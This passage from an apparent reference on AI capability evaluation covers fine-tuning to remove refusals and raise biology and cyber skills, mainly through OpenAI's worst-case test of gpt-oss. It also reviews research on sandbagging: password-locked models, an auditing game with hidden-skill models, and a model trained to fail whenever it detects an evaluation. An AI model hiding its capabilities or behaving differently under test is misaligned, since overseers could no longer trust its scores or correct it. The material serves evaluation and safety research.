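A useful report would include the number of training steps and tokens, the source and cost of the data, the computing time, and the number of training runs tried. The number of steps alone is not enough, because steps can contain different amounts of text and a larger model needs more computation for the same text. Evaluators should also say whether the score was still rising when they stopped. If it was, more training would probably have raised it further, so a score just below the danger level offers little reassurance.

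The experiment does not show how long filtering would protect a leading open-weight model. The test models were small, had no training as chat assistants and could answer barely half of the original WMDP-Bio questions before filtering. Multiple-choice questions are also a poor test of whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work. The researchers describe their results as a lower bound on the worst case, since other attacks might work better.

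The filtered models could still answer questions when the researchers put the relevant information in the prompt, and none of the defenses they tested withstood further training combined with reference material. Evaluators should therefore give a fine-tuned model the same search tools and documents that a threat actor would have. Filtering also appears to do little to preserve refusals, because a model can agree to a harmful request without specialist knowledge. A developer that filters its data still needs to test the model with its refusals removed.

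### Recommended elicitation by release type

The table's recommendations are this reference's own inference, since neither NIST nor NTIA matches fine-tuning methods to release types in this way. Evaluators can stop once the model reaches the danger level, unless they need to know how far the model could exceed it.

| Release type | Removing refusals | Capability fine-tuning | Safeguards that still operate |
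|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, query access only | Test a helpful-only model, or fine-tune to remove refusals | Optional for this threat; report its absence | Refusals, filters, monitoring and withdrawal |
| Closed model with a fine-tuning service | Fine-tune through the service, then again without its data screening | Do the same, with data and a budget that a customer could supply | Data screening, filters, monitoring and withdrawal |
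| Closed model that a capable group might steal | Test a helpful-only model, or fine-tune to remove refusals | Yes, with a well-funded group's budget | Security before the theft; afterwards, only gaps in the model's knowledge |
| API release now, weights planned later | Follow the row for the current type of access, then the open-weight row before publishing the weights | Complete it before publishing the weights | All of the developer's safeguards until publication |
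| Open-weight model | Yes, before release | Yes, with tools and a stated budget; give comparable public models the same training | Only gaps in the model's knowledge, and only up to the training budget tested |

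## Running the fine-tuning step: OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran both kinds of fine-tuning on gpt-oss before publishing the model's weights in August 2025, and described the work in enough detail for other evaluators to learn from. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argued against relying on the measure developers usually reported, how often a new open-weight model refuses unsafe requests, because a determined attacker would change the model first. The team therefore trained gpt-oss as such an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. On most of OpenAI's own tests, the trained model still scored below the company's o3 model, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" danger level.

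An evaluator who wants to do the same would work in roughly this order:

1. Describe the threat actor and set a training budget to match.
2. Choose a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and score it before any extra training.
3. Divide the tasks into training, validation and test sets.
4. Train the model to stop refusing, then score it again.
5. Train it for skill in the domain, with the tools an attacker would have, and use the validation set to decide when to stop.
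6. Check that its general ability survived.
7. Run the test set on the trained model and on comparison models.
8. Lock up or delete the trained model.

OpenAI did most of this. Its main omissions were a published stopping rule for biology and equal training for the comparison models.

### The threat actor and the budget

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, the means to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could train gpt-oss much further but could not build an equally good model from scratch. To imitate the attacker, the team used OpenAI's best methods of reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Few criminal groups could match those methods, which makes them suitable for a worst-case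 test.

The assumed budget is large even compared with the cost of training the original model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, a seven-figure sum like the assumed budget. The imagined attacker therefore probably lacks expertise and data more than money.

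Wallace and colleagues describe how well funded their hypothetical attacker was, but they do not report how many training steps they ran or what the runs cost. OpenAI told reviewers that it would follow up on cost estimates. Without knowing how much training the model received, it is hard to say which real attackers the result applies to.

The threat model also left out well-funded organizations with no bad intent. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the new weights. An attacker who started from that version would need far less money and skill. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider this case. Wallace and colleagues do acknowledge that training for ordinary scientific or security work can improve a model's dangerous skills as a side effect.

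### The checkpoint and the two kinds of training

The team worked on a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. The checkpoint's abilities were similar to those of the finished model. Starting before the model is finished gives a developer time to act on the results. However, later training can change the model, so the evaluator should repeat at least the inexpensive tests on the release version. The scores in OpenAI's model card come from the release version, so they are not exactly comparable with those in the paper.

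To remove refusals, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as the science benchmark GPQA with minor adjustments to the training settings. By contrast, CAISI's jailbreaks of GLM-5.2 often made that model's answers worse.

The team also scored this intermediate version, which shows how much of the total gain came from the model no longer refusing. On one biology test, the original model scored zero because it refused every question. Without the intermediate score, the whole improvement could have looked like newly learned biology.

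For capability fine-tuning in biology, the model then practiced using a web browser and trained on specialist questions from public, internal and computer-generated sources. Early experiments had shown that it was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team added training material on that skill. For cybersecurity, the model practiced on hacking exercises in an isolated computing environment, with standard security tools and a browser.

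### Keeping the test out of the training

The cyber study shows a clean way to divide tasks between training and testing. The team trained the model on 264 exercises, mostly at high school and college level. It used Cybench, a set of hacking challenges that CAISI also uses, to decide when to stop training, after removing those that overlapped with its other sets. It kept professional-level exercises for the final test. The drawback is that the trained model's scores on the easier exercises aren't meaningful, because it was trained on them.

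A browser can undo this separation, so the team had o3 search for websites that contained solutions or source code, then blocked those sites. The team also blocked any page that contained an exercise's answer and, in most cases, its name. They saw no cheating through the browser. For some of the biology tests, OpenAI also used software to flag suspicious browsing, and people checked every flagged case.

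The separation between training and test questions was weaker in biology. The questions were different, but some came from the same benchmark collection or outside partner, so the model could still have become familiar with the style of the test. OpenAI partly addressed this with a new test, TroubleshootingBench, for which scientists wrote up laboratory procedures that they had used and that were not available online.

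Wallace and colleagues do not name a separate validation set for biology either. They show the model's score on one of the final tests rising during training. If a team picks the version with the best test score, that score will tend to be too high. This error is cautious in a study that concludes a model is safe, but critics could fairly object to it in a study that concludes a model is dangerous.

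### Where the biology scores rose

The table combines the results of Wallace and colleagues with the human baselines from the model card. The open-weight models used for comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss | Against o3 | Against open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response (long answers about biological threats) | About 20% | Rose from 0% to above the baseline | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
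| Tacit Knowledge (multiple choice) | 80% for the experts' most common answers; 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Between the two baselines | 1 point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published procedures) | 54%; the median expert scored 42% | Below both | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished procedures) | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below | Lower | Higher by a statistically significant margin |

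Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding a browser. The specialist training material contributed less, and even the material aimed at laboratory mistakes did not bring the model up to the experts' level. At least for this model, an evaluator on a small budget could therefore have achieved much of the gain by removing refusals and adding a browser. However, the browser's share of the gain includes the effect of training the model to use it better.

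OpenAI's conclusion depends heavily on the two tests of laboratory troubleshooting, because only on those did the fine-tuned model score clearly below human experts. It scored above the expert baseline on Gryphon Free Response and above one of the two baselines on Tacit Knowledge. If OpenAI had set the danger level on Tacit Knowledge at 63%, the model would have exceeded it.

Those tests are also small. The team scored models on 52 TroubleshootingBench questions, which by the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 13 points for a model near the 36.4% baseline. The baseline is uncertain too, since it is the 80th percentile of just 12 experts' scores. Even so, gpt-oss beat the open-weight rivals on these questions both before and after fine-tuning, so it probably added to what open models could do.

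The team had the model answer each biology question several times and took the most common answer, but this did not improve its scores. This is a sensible test for biology, because an attacker who can't recognize the right answer gains little from having many to choose from.

The nonprofit SecureBio supplied four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. SecureBio also did manual red-teaming and longer tasks, and in that wider assessment it rated the model below o3 in reliability and depth.

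OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's original training. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without that reduction, and found similar biology scores. They took this as a sign that more biology training might not bring an attacker quick gains. This seems to conflict with the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, in which filtering the training data removed most of a model's knowledge about biological threats, but they tried to remove the subject altogether, whereas halving a dataset leaves many examples of each fact. Wallace and colleagues also filtered out some hazardous documents entirely, and concede that adding those back, which they did not try, might raise the scores further.

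### Why the cyber scores barely moved

On professional-level hacking exercises, the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original, but within the margin of error. In the model card, OpenAI reports that the fine-tuned model scored 3 points below o3. These scores count an exercise as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds.

The published error bars are narrower than readers might assume. Wallace and colleagues label them 95% intervals but report using the 5th and 95th percentiles of their resampled results, which gives a 90% interval. They also resampled only the attempts at each exercise, not the exercises themselves, so the bars do not show how the score might change with a different set of exercises.

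The team also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, where an attacker must carry out a series of steps. Without hints, every model scored zero, including o3. According to the model card, OpenAI ran 30 trials per evaluation. If that means 30 trials on each network, a model could fail all 30 on one network and still have a success rate of almost 10% per attempt. An attacker with that rate would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts. Failure on all five networks makes an overall rate that high much less likely.

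Wallace and colleagues give convincing reasons for the small effect. The original model never refused on the cyber tests, so removing refusals could not help. The browser also helped little, because the trained model did not try to use it in 74% of attempts and found useful information in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, such as wasting time on slow commands, misreading tool output or giving up on a promising approach. The model had already been trained extensively in these skills, and a few hundred hacking exercises did not fix the remaining weaknesses.

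The team also trained gpt-oss to imitate successful solutions from another OpenAI model, and had gpt-oss propose several next steps and choose the best. None of the extra methods added more than four points.

More attempts would eventually raise the score. Wallace and colleagues modeled the percentage of exercises solved at least once in $k$ attempts as:

$$\text{pass@}k = 100\left(1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right)$$

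Here $p$ is the chance of success on one attempt, and $\alpha$ measures how independent repeated attempts are. They are fully independent if $\alpha = 1$, and a lower value means the model tends to repeat its mistakes. If $p$ were 5%, for example, reaching a 75% chance of success would take about 27 attempts with $\alpha = 1$, but about 730 with $\alpha = 0.5$.

The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional-level exercises. They extrapolated this number from a fitted curve, so it is not very reliable. Wallace and colleagues point out that a well-resourced group could make hundreds of attempts when searching public code for flaws on its own computers. The same number of attempts against a live system would probably attract attention. Evaluators should therefore choose the number of attempts to suit the attack.

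### How the step can fail

A fine-tuning run can produce a misleading score in several ways, and some of them make a dangerous model look safe.

| Failure | How it shows | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized test items | A large gain on public tests and a small one on new questions | Score the original and trained models on unpublished questions |
| Damaged general ability | Lower scores on unrelated tests, or more errors with formatting and tools | Run a general test before and after each stage of training |
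| Too little training | The validation score is still rising when training stops | Continue training, try more data, and publish the curve |
| Gains that do not transfer | Better results on tasks like those in training, but not on longer or more realistic ones | Keep a harder type of task out of the training data |

Memorizing test answers makes a model look more dangerous than it is. Suppose a model scores 50 on both a public test and an unpublished one of similar difficulty. After training, it scores 80 on the public test and 55 on the unpublished one. The evaluators can attribute about 5 points of the 30-point public gain to added skill, and they should suspect that the other 25 come from overlap between the training data and the public test.

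If fine-tuning damages a model's general ability, the evaluation understates the danger, because the model may know more about the domain but be worse at reasoning or using tools. If training lowers the test score, evaluators should report the higher score from the earlier version, since an attacker would keep that version. OpenAI's check of general ability with GPQA worked well for the refusal training, but it would be less useful after the biology training, which included some GPQA questions. Evaluators should keep the test they use for this check out of every training set.

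A score that does not change after fine-tuning, as in OpenAI's cyber study, is harder to interpret. The model may have reached its limit, or it may have had too little training or the wrong kind. The transcripts support the first explanation, since most failures had little to do with cybersecurity knowledge. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also used simple scaffolds, although other researchers had improved results by having several agents share the work. The result therefore applies only to the training and data they tried.

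The cyber results also show why a harder set of tasks is useful. If the professional-level score had risen by 20 points while the score on the simulated networks stayed at zero, the model would have improved at exercises but still been unable to carry out a whole attack. Evaluators would then need to decide which result matters for their threat actor, since someone who already knows how to run an attack might only need help with individual steps.

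Some refusals can also survive the training. OpenAI reported refusal rates before and after training and counted refusals separately from other failures. It confirmed that the model never refused on ProtocolQA, so its low score there reflects a lack of skill or poor elicitation rather than open refusals.

### Handling the trained model

A successful run leaves the evaluator with a more dangerous model than it started with. OpenAI did not release its fine-tuned versions, and Wallace and colleagues described their methods only in general terms to avoid instructing attackers. They do not say how the company stored the weights, who could use them or whether it deleted them.

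An evaluator should settle those matters before training starts. The trained weights, the intermediate versions and any transcripts that contain harmful answers need at least as much protection as the original model, even if the original is about to become public. Only named people should have access, and the plan should give a date for deleting the weights or a reason for keeping them. Outside testers such as SecureBio can work through a monitored interface, so they never need a copy of the weights.

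A model trained for hacking also needs containment while it runs. OpenAI blocked websites known to contain solutions in order to prevent cheating, but this would not stop an agent from attacking a live system through some other website. An evaluator would also need to strictly limit which computers the agent can reach.

### From the scores to the release decision

OpenAI made two comparisons, and used the one with o3 to assess absolute risk. It had judged o3 to be below the "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful extra help to create a known threat. If fine-tuned gpt-oss is no more capable than o3, it should be below that level too.

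This reasoning depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly. In biology, OpenAI used a helpful-only version of o3 with a browser but did not give it the same capability fine-tuning as gpt-oss. This difference makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to o3, so the comparison is more cautious. But if OpenAI underestimated o3 by testing it with too little elicitation, o3 would be a poor guide to where the danger level lies. There is little room for such an error because, as METR notes, o3 was close to the threshold and had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA.

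The comparison with other open-weight models was meant to measure marginal risk. The team again fine-tuned only its own model, because it lacked the capacity to train all the others. Wallace and colleagues admit that this underestimates what the other models could do. But the gap was small even with gpt-oss's advantage, so equal training would probably have made it smaller still. An evaluator can save money the same way, by fine-tuning the new model first and training the older models only if the new one scores clearly higher.

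OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the "High" level in biology or cybersecurity, even after fine-tuning. OpenAI then released the weights. Wallace and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the version for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) left out the results' role in that decision and wrote that the results led them to believe the net new harm was limited.

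Like NTIA, they also warned that small increases in marginal risk can add up over successive releases.

### What the outside reviewers changed

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method before OpenAI released gpt-oss. OpenAI says it asked them to review the work rather than repeat it because the fine-tuning took so many resources. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked as urgent.

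The review improved the study. METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA. An earlier version of the test had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version for the final study. METR also asked for training material closer to ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added it. Without that material, a low score could have simply reflected a lack of training for the task.

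OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations:

- Reviewers wanted it to generate several answers and select the best one across all the evaluations. OpenAI replied that it had partly tested this elsewhere and expected little further gain.
- It also kept ProtocolQA in its criteria, despite a recommendation to drop the test because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI said that removing it would leave a major gap.
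- The third recommendation was to estimate what someone could achieve by using a closed model and turning to an open one whenever the closed model refused. OpenAI said that closed models rarely refuse the harmless questions in its tests, so the comparison would reveal little.

OpenAI's last reply is reasonable for its own tests, but it does not answer the reviewers' concern. An attacker would ask harmful questions, which closed models refuse far more often than harmless ones. Because the study used harmless substitute questions, it cannot measure how much an open model would help an attacker when closed models refuse.

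METR's main unresolved complaint was that OpenAI has not published clear criteria for "High" capability, such as which expert baselines a model must exceed. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Tacit Knowledge has two baselines, and if outsiders don't know which one OpenAI uses, they can't check its conclusion from the published scores.

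The review also had limits. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days with data it could obtain, which ruled out any long effort to collect expert material. METR did not evaluate whether OpenAI should release the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and final papers, though METR says it did not change its conclusions.

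### How the comparisons have aged

OpenAI had planned to use DeepSeek R1-0528 as its main baseline for comparison with open-weight rivals, but Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through the study. They were too late for SecureBio's tests, so OpenAI ran its own follow-up. An evaluator should expect new models to come out during a study and keep the test setup ready to run on them.

Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then, especially in cybersecurity. By July 2026, Kimi K3 had completed a whole attack on a simulated company network. OpenAI used different networks, so the results are not directly comparable. But OpenAI's finding that every model failed on its networks applies to the models of mid-2025 and is no longer a useful guide to what open models can do.

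Anyone who still relies on the upper limit OpenAI found for gpt-oss would need to fine-tune the model again, using any better training methods and data that have appeared since August 2025.

Evaluators should be especially careful about applying the cyber result to newer models. Training on hacking exercises added little to gpt-oss because general weaknesses in long tasks held the model back. A model that handles long tasks well but has seen few examples of attacks could gain much more from the same training. The Decoder's unproven explanation of Kimi K3's uneven scores describes such a model. OpenAI's result is therefore a poor reason to skip capability fine-tuning on K3, though the study remains a good guide to how to do it.

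## How much fine-tuning changes a result, and how to read a test without it

Fine-tuning barely changed gpt-oss's scores on hacking exercises. OpenAI had good evidence that the model had reached its limit but could not confirm this, because nobody knew the model's true ability. To measure how well an elicitation method works, researchers need a model whose ability they already know, which they can make by training a capable model to hide a skill.

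### Models with a hidden skill

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The researchers used the password to measure each model's full ability, then tried to recover that ability without it. If $s_0$ is the score without the password, $s_{pw}$ the score with it, and $s_e$ the score after elicitation, the share of the hidden skill recovered is:

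$$R = \frac{s_e - s_0}{s_{pw} - s_0}$$

Most of the locked models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. The main tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark.

On tasks with long answers, training on a single correct solution often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 solutions worked little better than 4. Recovering it on MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a model learns less from a one-letter answer than from a full solution.

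Fine-tuning worked less well when the examples were poor. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but stayed below their own full ability, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that this weakened the conclusions of an Anthropic test of Claude 3, which had used examples from an earlier Claude model. When the models learned to explain errors in code, they fell far short of their full ability even with good examples, probably because they could not imitate them well.

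The team also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to grade answers but no correct examples. It recovered most of the coding skill. It did worse in mathematics because the locked models imitated a model so weak at mathematics that they rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

An evaluator of weapons-related skills could easily face both problems. Expert-written solutions are expensive, and if a model fails every attempt at a hard task, reinforcement learning has no successes to reinforce. A low score after fine-tuning is therefore much more informative if the evaluators had good examples or the model succeeded at least occasionally.

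### Where prompting was enough

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that in that study, prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden skills, while steering failed. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

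How well prompting works depends partly on how firmly the researchers hid the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues said they had made no special effort to protect their locked models against jailbreaks, so those models were a poor test of prompting. A later experiment pitted evaluators against people trying to fool them.

### The British auditing game

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model conceals its true capabilities. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tests.

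Two of the five models were sandbagging, and the red team had made both from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Cedar imitated a smaller Llama model on many kinds of task unless it received a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and its "password" was a subtle change in the spacing of its tool instructions. The other three were not sandbagging, though the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to arouse suspicion.

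The blue team first did 160 hours of work without being able to train the models. It read transcripts, examined the models' internal signals and tried many prompts, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses. It classified only one model correctly and concluded that Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers, was the only model fit to deploy. Prompts raised Cedar's scores less than they raised the scores of some models that were not sandbagging.

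The blue team had another 80 hours in which it could fine-tune the models. It trained four of the five models on a single correct solution to a task from the test, written by a stronger model, and did not have time to train the fifth. This exposed Cedar as sandbagging, but the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. It also had no time to train any model on the hacking challenges, so Oak's result comes from an analysis after the game, when the researchers knew which models were sandbagging.

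| Model | Hidden skill | Gain after training on one example | Gain with the password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Many kinds of task | Enough to exceed its score with the password | At least 10 points on several tests |
| Oak | Hacking challenges only | About 35 points on hacking challenges | 13 points |
| Baobab | None | 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a science test | Not applicable |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for comparison | None | 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks | Not applicable |

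The results depended heavily on the training task. Training Cedar on one science question raised its score on hacking challenges by 17 points. Training Oak on a reasoning task raised its score on similar reasoning tasks by 7 points but did not improve its hacking score.

Greenblatt and colleagues found that training a model on one subject where it was hiding its ability could recover hidden skills in others, even when each subject had its own password. Training on subjects where the model wasn't hiding its ability worked poorly, as it did with Oak. Evaluators who train a model only on harmless tasks could therefore miss a skill that it hides only on dangerous ones.

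Fine-tuning to remove refusals did not recover the hidden skills of either sandbagging model. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on the capability tests mostly fell too. Earlier studies had recovered hidden skills through fine-tuning, often with training data much closer to the tests. A model can stop refusing and still give deliberately weak answers, so testing a helpful-only model (one trained not to refuse) does not rule out sandbagging.

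Taylor and colleagues recommend training on the tested task to remove sandbagging, rather than trying to prove that a model is sandbagging. They warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms for its own reasons. The latter might behave well in training but keep underperforming elsewhere, or fail so consistently that reinforcement learning has no successes to reward. Their experiment had only one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice game, so it cannot provide general success rates.

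### Work from 2026

Le and colleagues revisited the finding that steering fails, using eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They compared each model's internal signals when it answered honestly and when it underperformed, then set a few signals to their honest values. On multiple-choice questions, this method recovered 94–101% of the hidden performance, about as much as fine-tuning did. It recovered 99% on one of Hofstätter and colleagues' own locked models, but only 44% on another.

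The method did not restore coherent answers in "circuit-broken" models, which had been trained to change their internal signals when the password was missing. It also needs examples of the model answering honestly, which Le and colleagues got from the password-locked models by using the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that an evaluator who knows the password has no need for elicitation. That paper instead supplied the beginning of the model's answer, which recovered part of the hidden skill and provided an approximate honest example.

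These methods could let evaluators avoid training the model, but they do not help anyone who lacks access to the weights. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that anyone able to make its edits to a model's internal signals could also fine-tune the model.

Le and colleagues trained one model without a password, using reinforcement learning to make it answer incorrectly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. Its accuracy was 85% without such a hint and 4% with one. Guessing would give about 25% on four-choice questions, so a score of 4% is evidence that the model could identify the correct answers. Cedar's answers gave no such evidence, because it made the same kinds of mistakes as a model that was actually weaker.

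These experiments show that fine-tuning can recover skills that prompting misses. None of them hid a skill in a leading model of 2026, so they don't show how often prompting misses skills in today's largest models.

### The objection that fine-tuning teaches the skill

A critic can object that a higher score after fine-tuning proves nothing about the original model, because the training may have taught it something new. Oak's result supports this objection. The password raised Oak's score by 13 points and training raised it by about 35, which makes $R$ about 270% by the formula above. The training therefore did much more than undo the sandbagging. The password may not have restored all of Oak's ability, but the simplest explanation is that the example also taught Oak how to approach the challenges.

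Fine-tuning also raised the scores of models that weren't hiding any ability, which suggests that it can teach new skills, though these models may already have had skills that ordinary prompts did not bring out. In an extreme case, training on one winning game of tic-tac-toe raised most models' scores to almost 100%, because the opponent always made the same moves and the model could repeat that game.

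Whether fine-tuning revealed a skill or taught it matters most for a closed model that people can only query, because a threat actor who can repeat the training gets the skill either way. If the model already had the skill, a clever prompt might reveal it too, so the developer should worry about jailbreaks and better prompting. If the training taught the skill, someone who can't train the model may be unable to get it.

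The distinction also affects which threat actors could obtain the skill. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) argue in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a few examples and little computation may be enough to bring out a skill that a model already has, while a new skill requires more information. They also explain that test scores cannot settle whether training brought out a skill or taught it, because models with and without the hidden skill can score the same before training, and both can improve with more data.

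Their proposed measure uses the whole course of training. Before the model trains on each example, researchers record its loss, a measure of how much the correct answer surprises it. They then subtract the average loss of the finished model on new examples, and add up the differences:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\right)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ just before training on it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average loss. The total, called excess description length (EDL), estimates how much useful information the model absorbed from the data. In a hypothetical example, two models start with a loss of 2 bits per example and finish at 0.5. The first makes the whole improvement after 10 examples, so it absorbed about 15 bits. The second takes 1,000 examples, so it absorbed about 1,500 bits. The first model probably had most of the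 skill before training.

This measure is promising, but it is not a finished test. Donoway and colleagues developed it with mathematical proofs and simplified models. They also show that a model can improve quickly at first just by learning the answer format, and that a single example can sometimes resolve a lot of uncertainty about a rule.

### Controls that help separate teaching from revealing

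The simplest control is to train on very few examples. One solved problem is unlikely to teach a model organic chemistry, so a large gain across many different chemistry problems would suggest that the model already knew much of the subject. The tic-tac-toe result shows why the test problems need to differ from the example. A small gain is harder to interpret, because the locked models in the 2024 study needed hundreds of examples on MMLU.

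Evaluators can also train only on related tasks and keep the tested subject out of the training data. If a model trains on routine laboratory calculations and then does much better at finding mistakes in virology procedures, the model did not learn the virology from that training. But a model like Oak would show no gain, and any gain could still come from better reasoning or formatting. In the auditing game, training the small Llama model on one programming task raised its score on the reasoning tasks by 10 points, as much as training on a reasoning task did.

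As another control, evaluators can give the same training to a comparison model that they have good reason to think is hiding nothing. Suppose the tested model's score rises from 20% to 32%, while the comparison model's rises from 18% to 28%. The tested model gained only 2 points more, so the result gives little reason to suspect a hidden skill. The comparison model should start with a similar score and similar general ability, because a much weaker model may learn less from the same examples.

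The choice of training data can still distort the comparison. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) discusses the related practice of training every model on a task before comparing them, so that none has an advantage just because it has seen more of that task. It warns that training the same base model on different reasoning datasets can produce substantially different scores. Evaluators who have the resources should repeat the comparison with a second dataset to see whether the difference between the models remains.

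In a further check that takes few resources, Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on answers from the same weak model that the locked models were already imitating. Scores still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Learning from correct answers cannot explain the rise, so some of the benefit of fine-tuning may come from disturbing whatever was holding the model back.

### The measured gain and the elicitation gap

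The measured gain from fine-tuning is the fine-tuned score minus the prompted score on the same held-out tasks, meaning tasks that evaluators used neither for training nor for choosing between versions of the model:

$$G = s_F - s_P$$

The blue team in the auditing game did not keep its tasks fully separate. It tested the model at several points in training and reported the version with the largest improvement on the evaluation, which tends to exaggerate the gain. If ten versions were equally skilled and each score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best score would be about 6 points too high on average. The blue team's scores were probably not independent, so the effect would have been smaller. It could still explain part of the 10-point gains, but could not plausibly explain Oak's 35-point gain.

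The measured gain is usually smaller than the full elicitation gap, which also includes whatever a threat actor could achieve with methods that the evaluators never tried. If $A$ is again the set of methods a threat actor could afford, and that set includes the fine-tuning, the gap left by a test that used only prompts is:

$$\max_{e \in A} s(e) - s_P = G + \left(\max_{e \in A} s(e) - s_F\right)$$

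Evaluators can measure $G$ but not the part in brackets, which depends on better data, longer training or tools that they did not use. If prompting gives 20%, fine-tuning gives 32%, and the best available method would give 45%, then prompting falls 25 points short of the best method, and the evaluators have measured 12 of those points.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 100 independent tasks and has decided that a score of 40% would be dangerous. The model solves 20 tasks with the evaluator's best prompts and 32 after fine-tuning.

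The usual 95% margin of error relies on the normal approximation, which treats the random error in the score as a bell curve. The margin is $1.96\sqrt{0.20 \times 0.80/100}$, or about 8 points, for the prompted score and $1.96\sqrt{0.32 \times 0.68/100}$, or about 9 points, for the fine-tuned score.

| Test | Score | 95% interval | Does it appear to rule out 40%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompts | 20% | About 12% to 28% | Yes |
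| After fine-tuning | 32% | About 23% to 41% | No |

An evaluator who only used prompting would have reported that the model was clearly below the danger level of 40%. The fine-tuned score of 32% is still below that level, so it does not show that the model is dangerous, but it is too close to 40% to justify such confidence.

The approximation is reasonable here because the model solved many tasks and failed many others in both tests. It works badly for scores near 0% or 100%. It also assumes that the tasks are independent. If the test had ten questions about each of ten laboratory procedures, a model that misunderstood one procedure might fail all ten questions about it, and the true intervals would be wider than the calculated ones.

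The fine-tuned result is also borderline. An evaluator who cared only about the upper limit might use a one-sided 95% bound, which replaces 1.96 with 1.645 and gives 39.7%, just under the danger level. Evaluators should therefore choose the method before they see the scores.

More tasks would reduce the random error. If the fine-tuned model still scored 32% on 200 tasks, its interval would be about 26% to 38%, and the evaluator could rule out 40% for that version of the model. But more tasks would not correct for poor elicitation. With 1,000 tasks, the prompted interval would narrow to about 18% to 22%, and its upper end would be even further below what the same model can do after fine-tuning.

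The 12-point gain has its own uncertainty, which depends on which tasks changed. Let $b$ be the number of tasks that only the fine-tuned version solved, and $c$ the number that only the prompted version solved. The 95% margin for the gain is about:

$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If the fine-tuned model solved the same 20 tasks as before and 12 new ones, the interval for the gain is about 6 to 18 points. If it solved 20 new tasks but failed 8 of the old ones, the interval is about 2 to 22. Evaluators should therefore keep the result for each task as well as the totals. To check that their sandbagging models did better with the password, Taylor and colleagues used McNemar's test, which accounts for this pairing by using only the tasks where the two results differ.

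### Reading a test without fine-tuning

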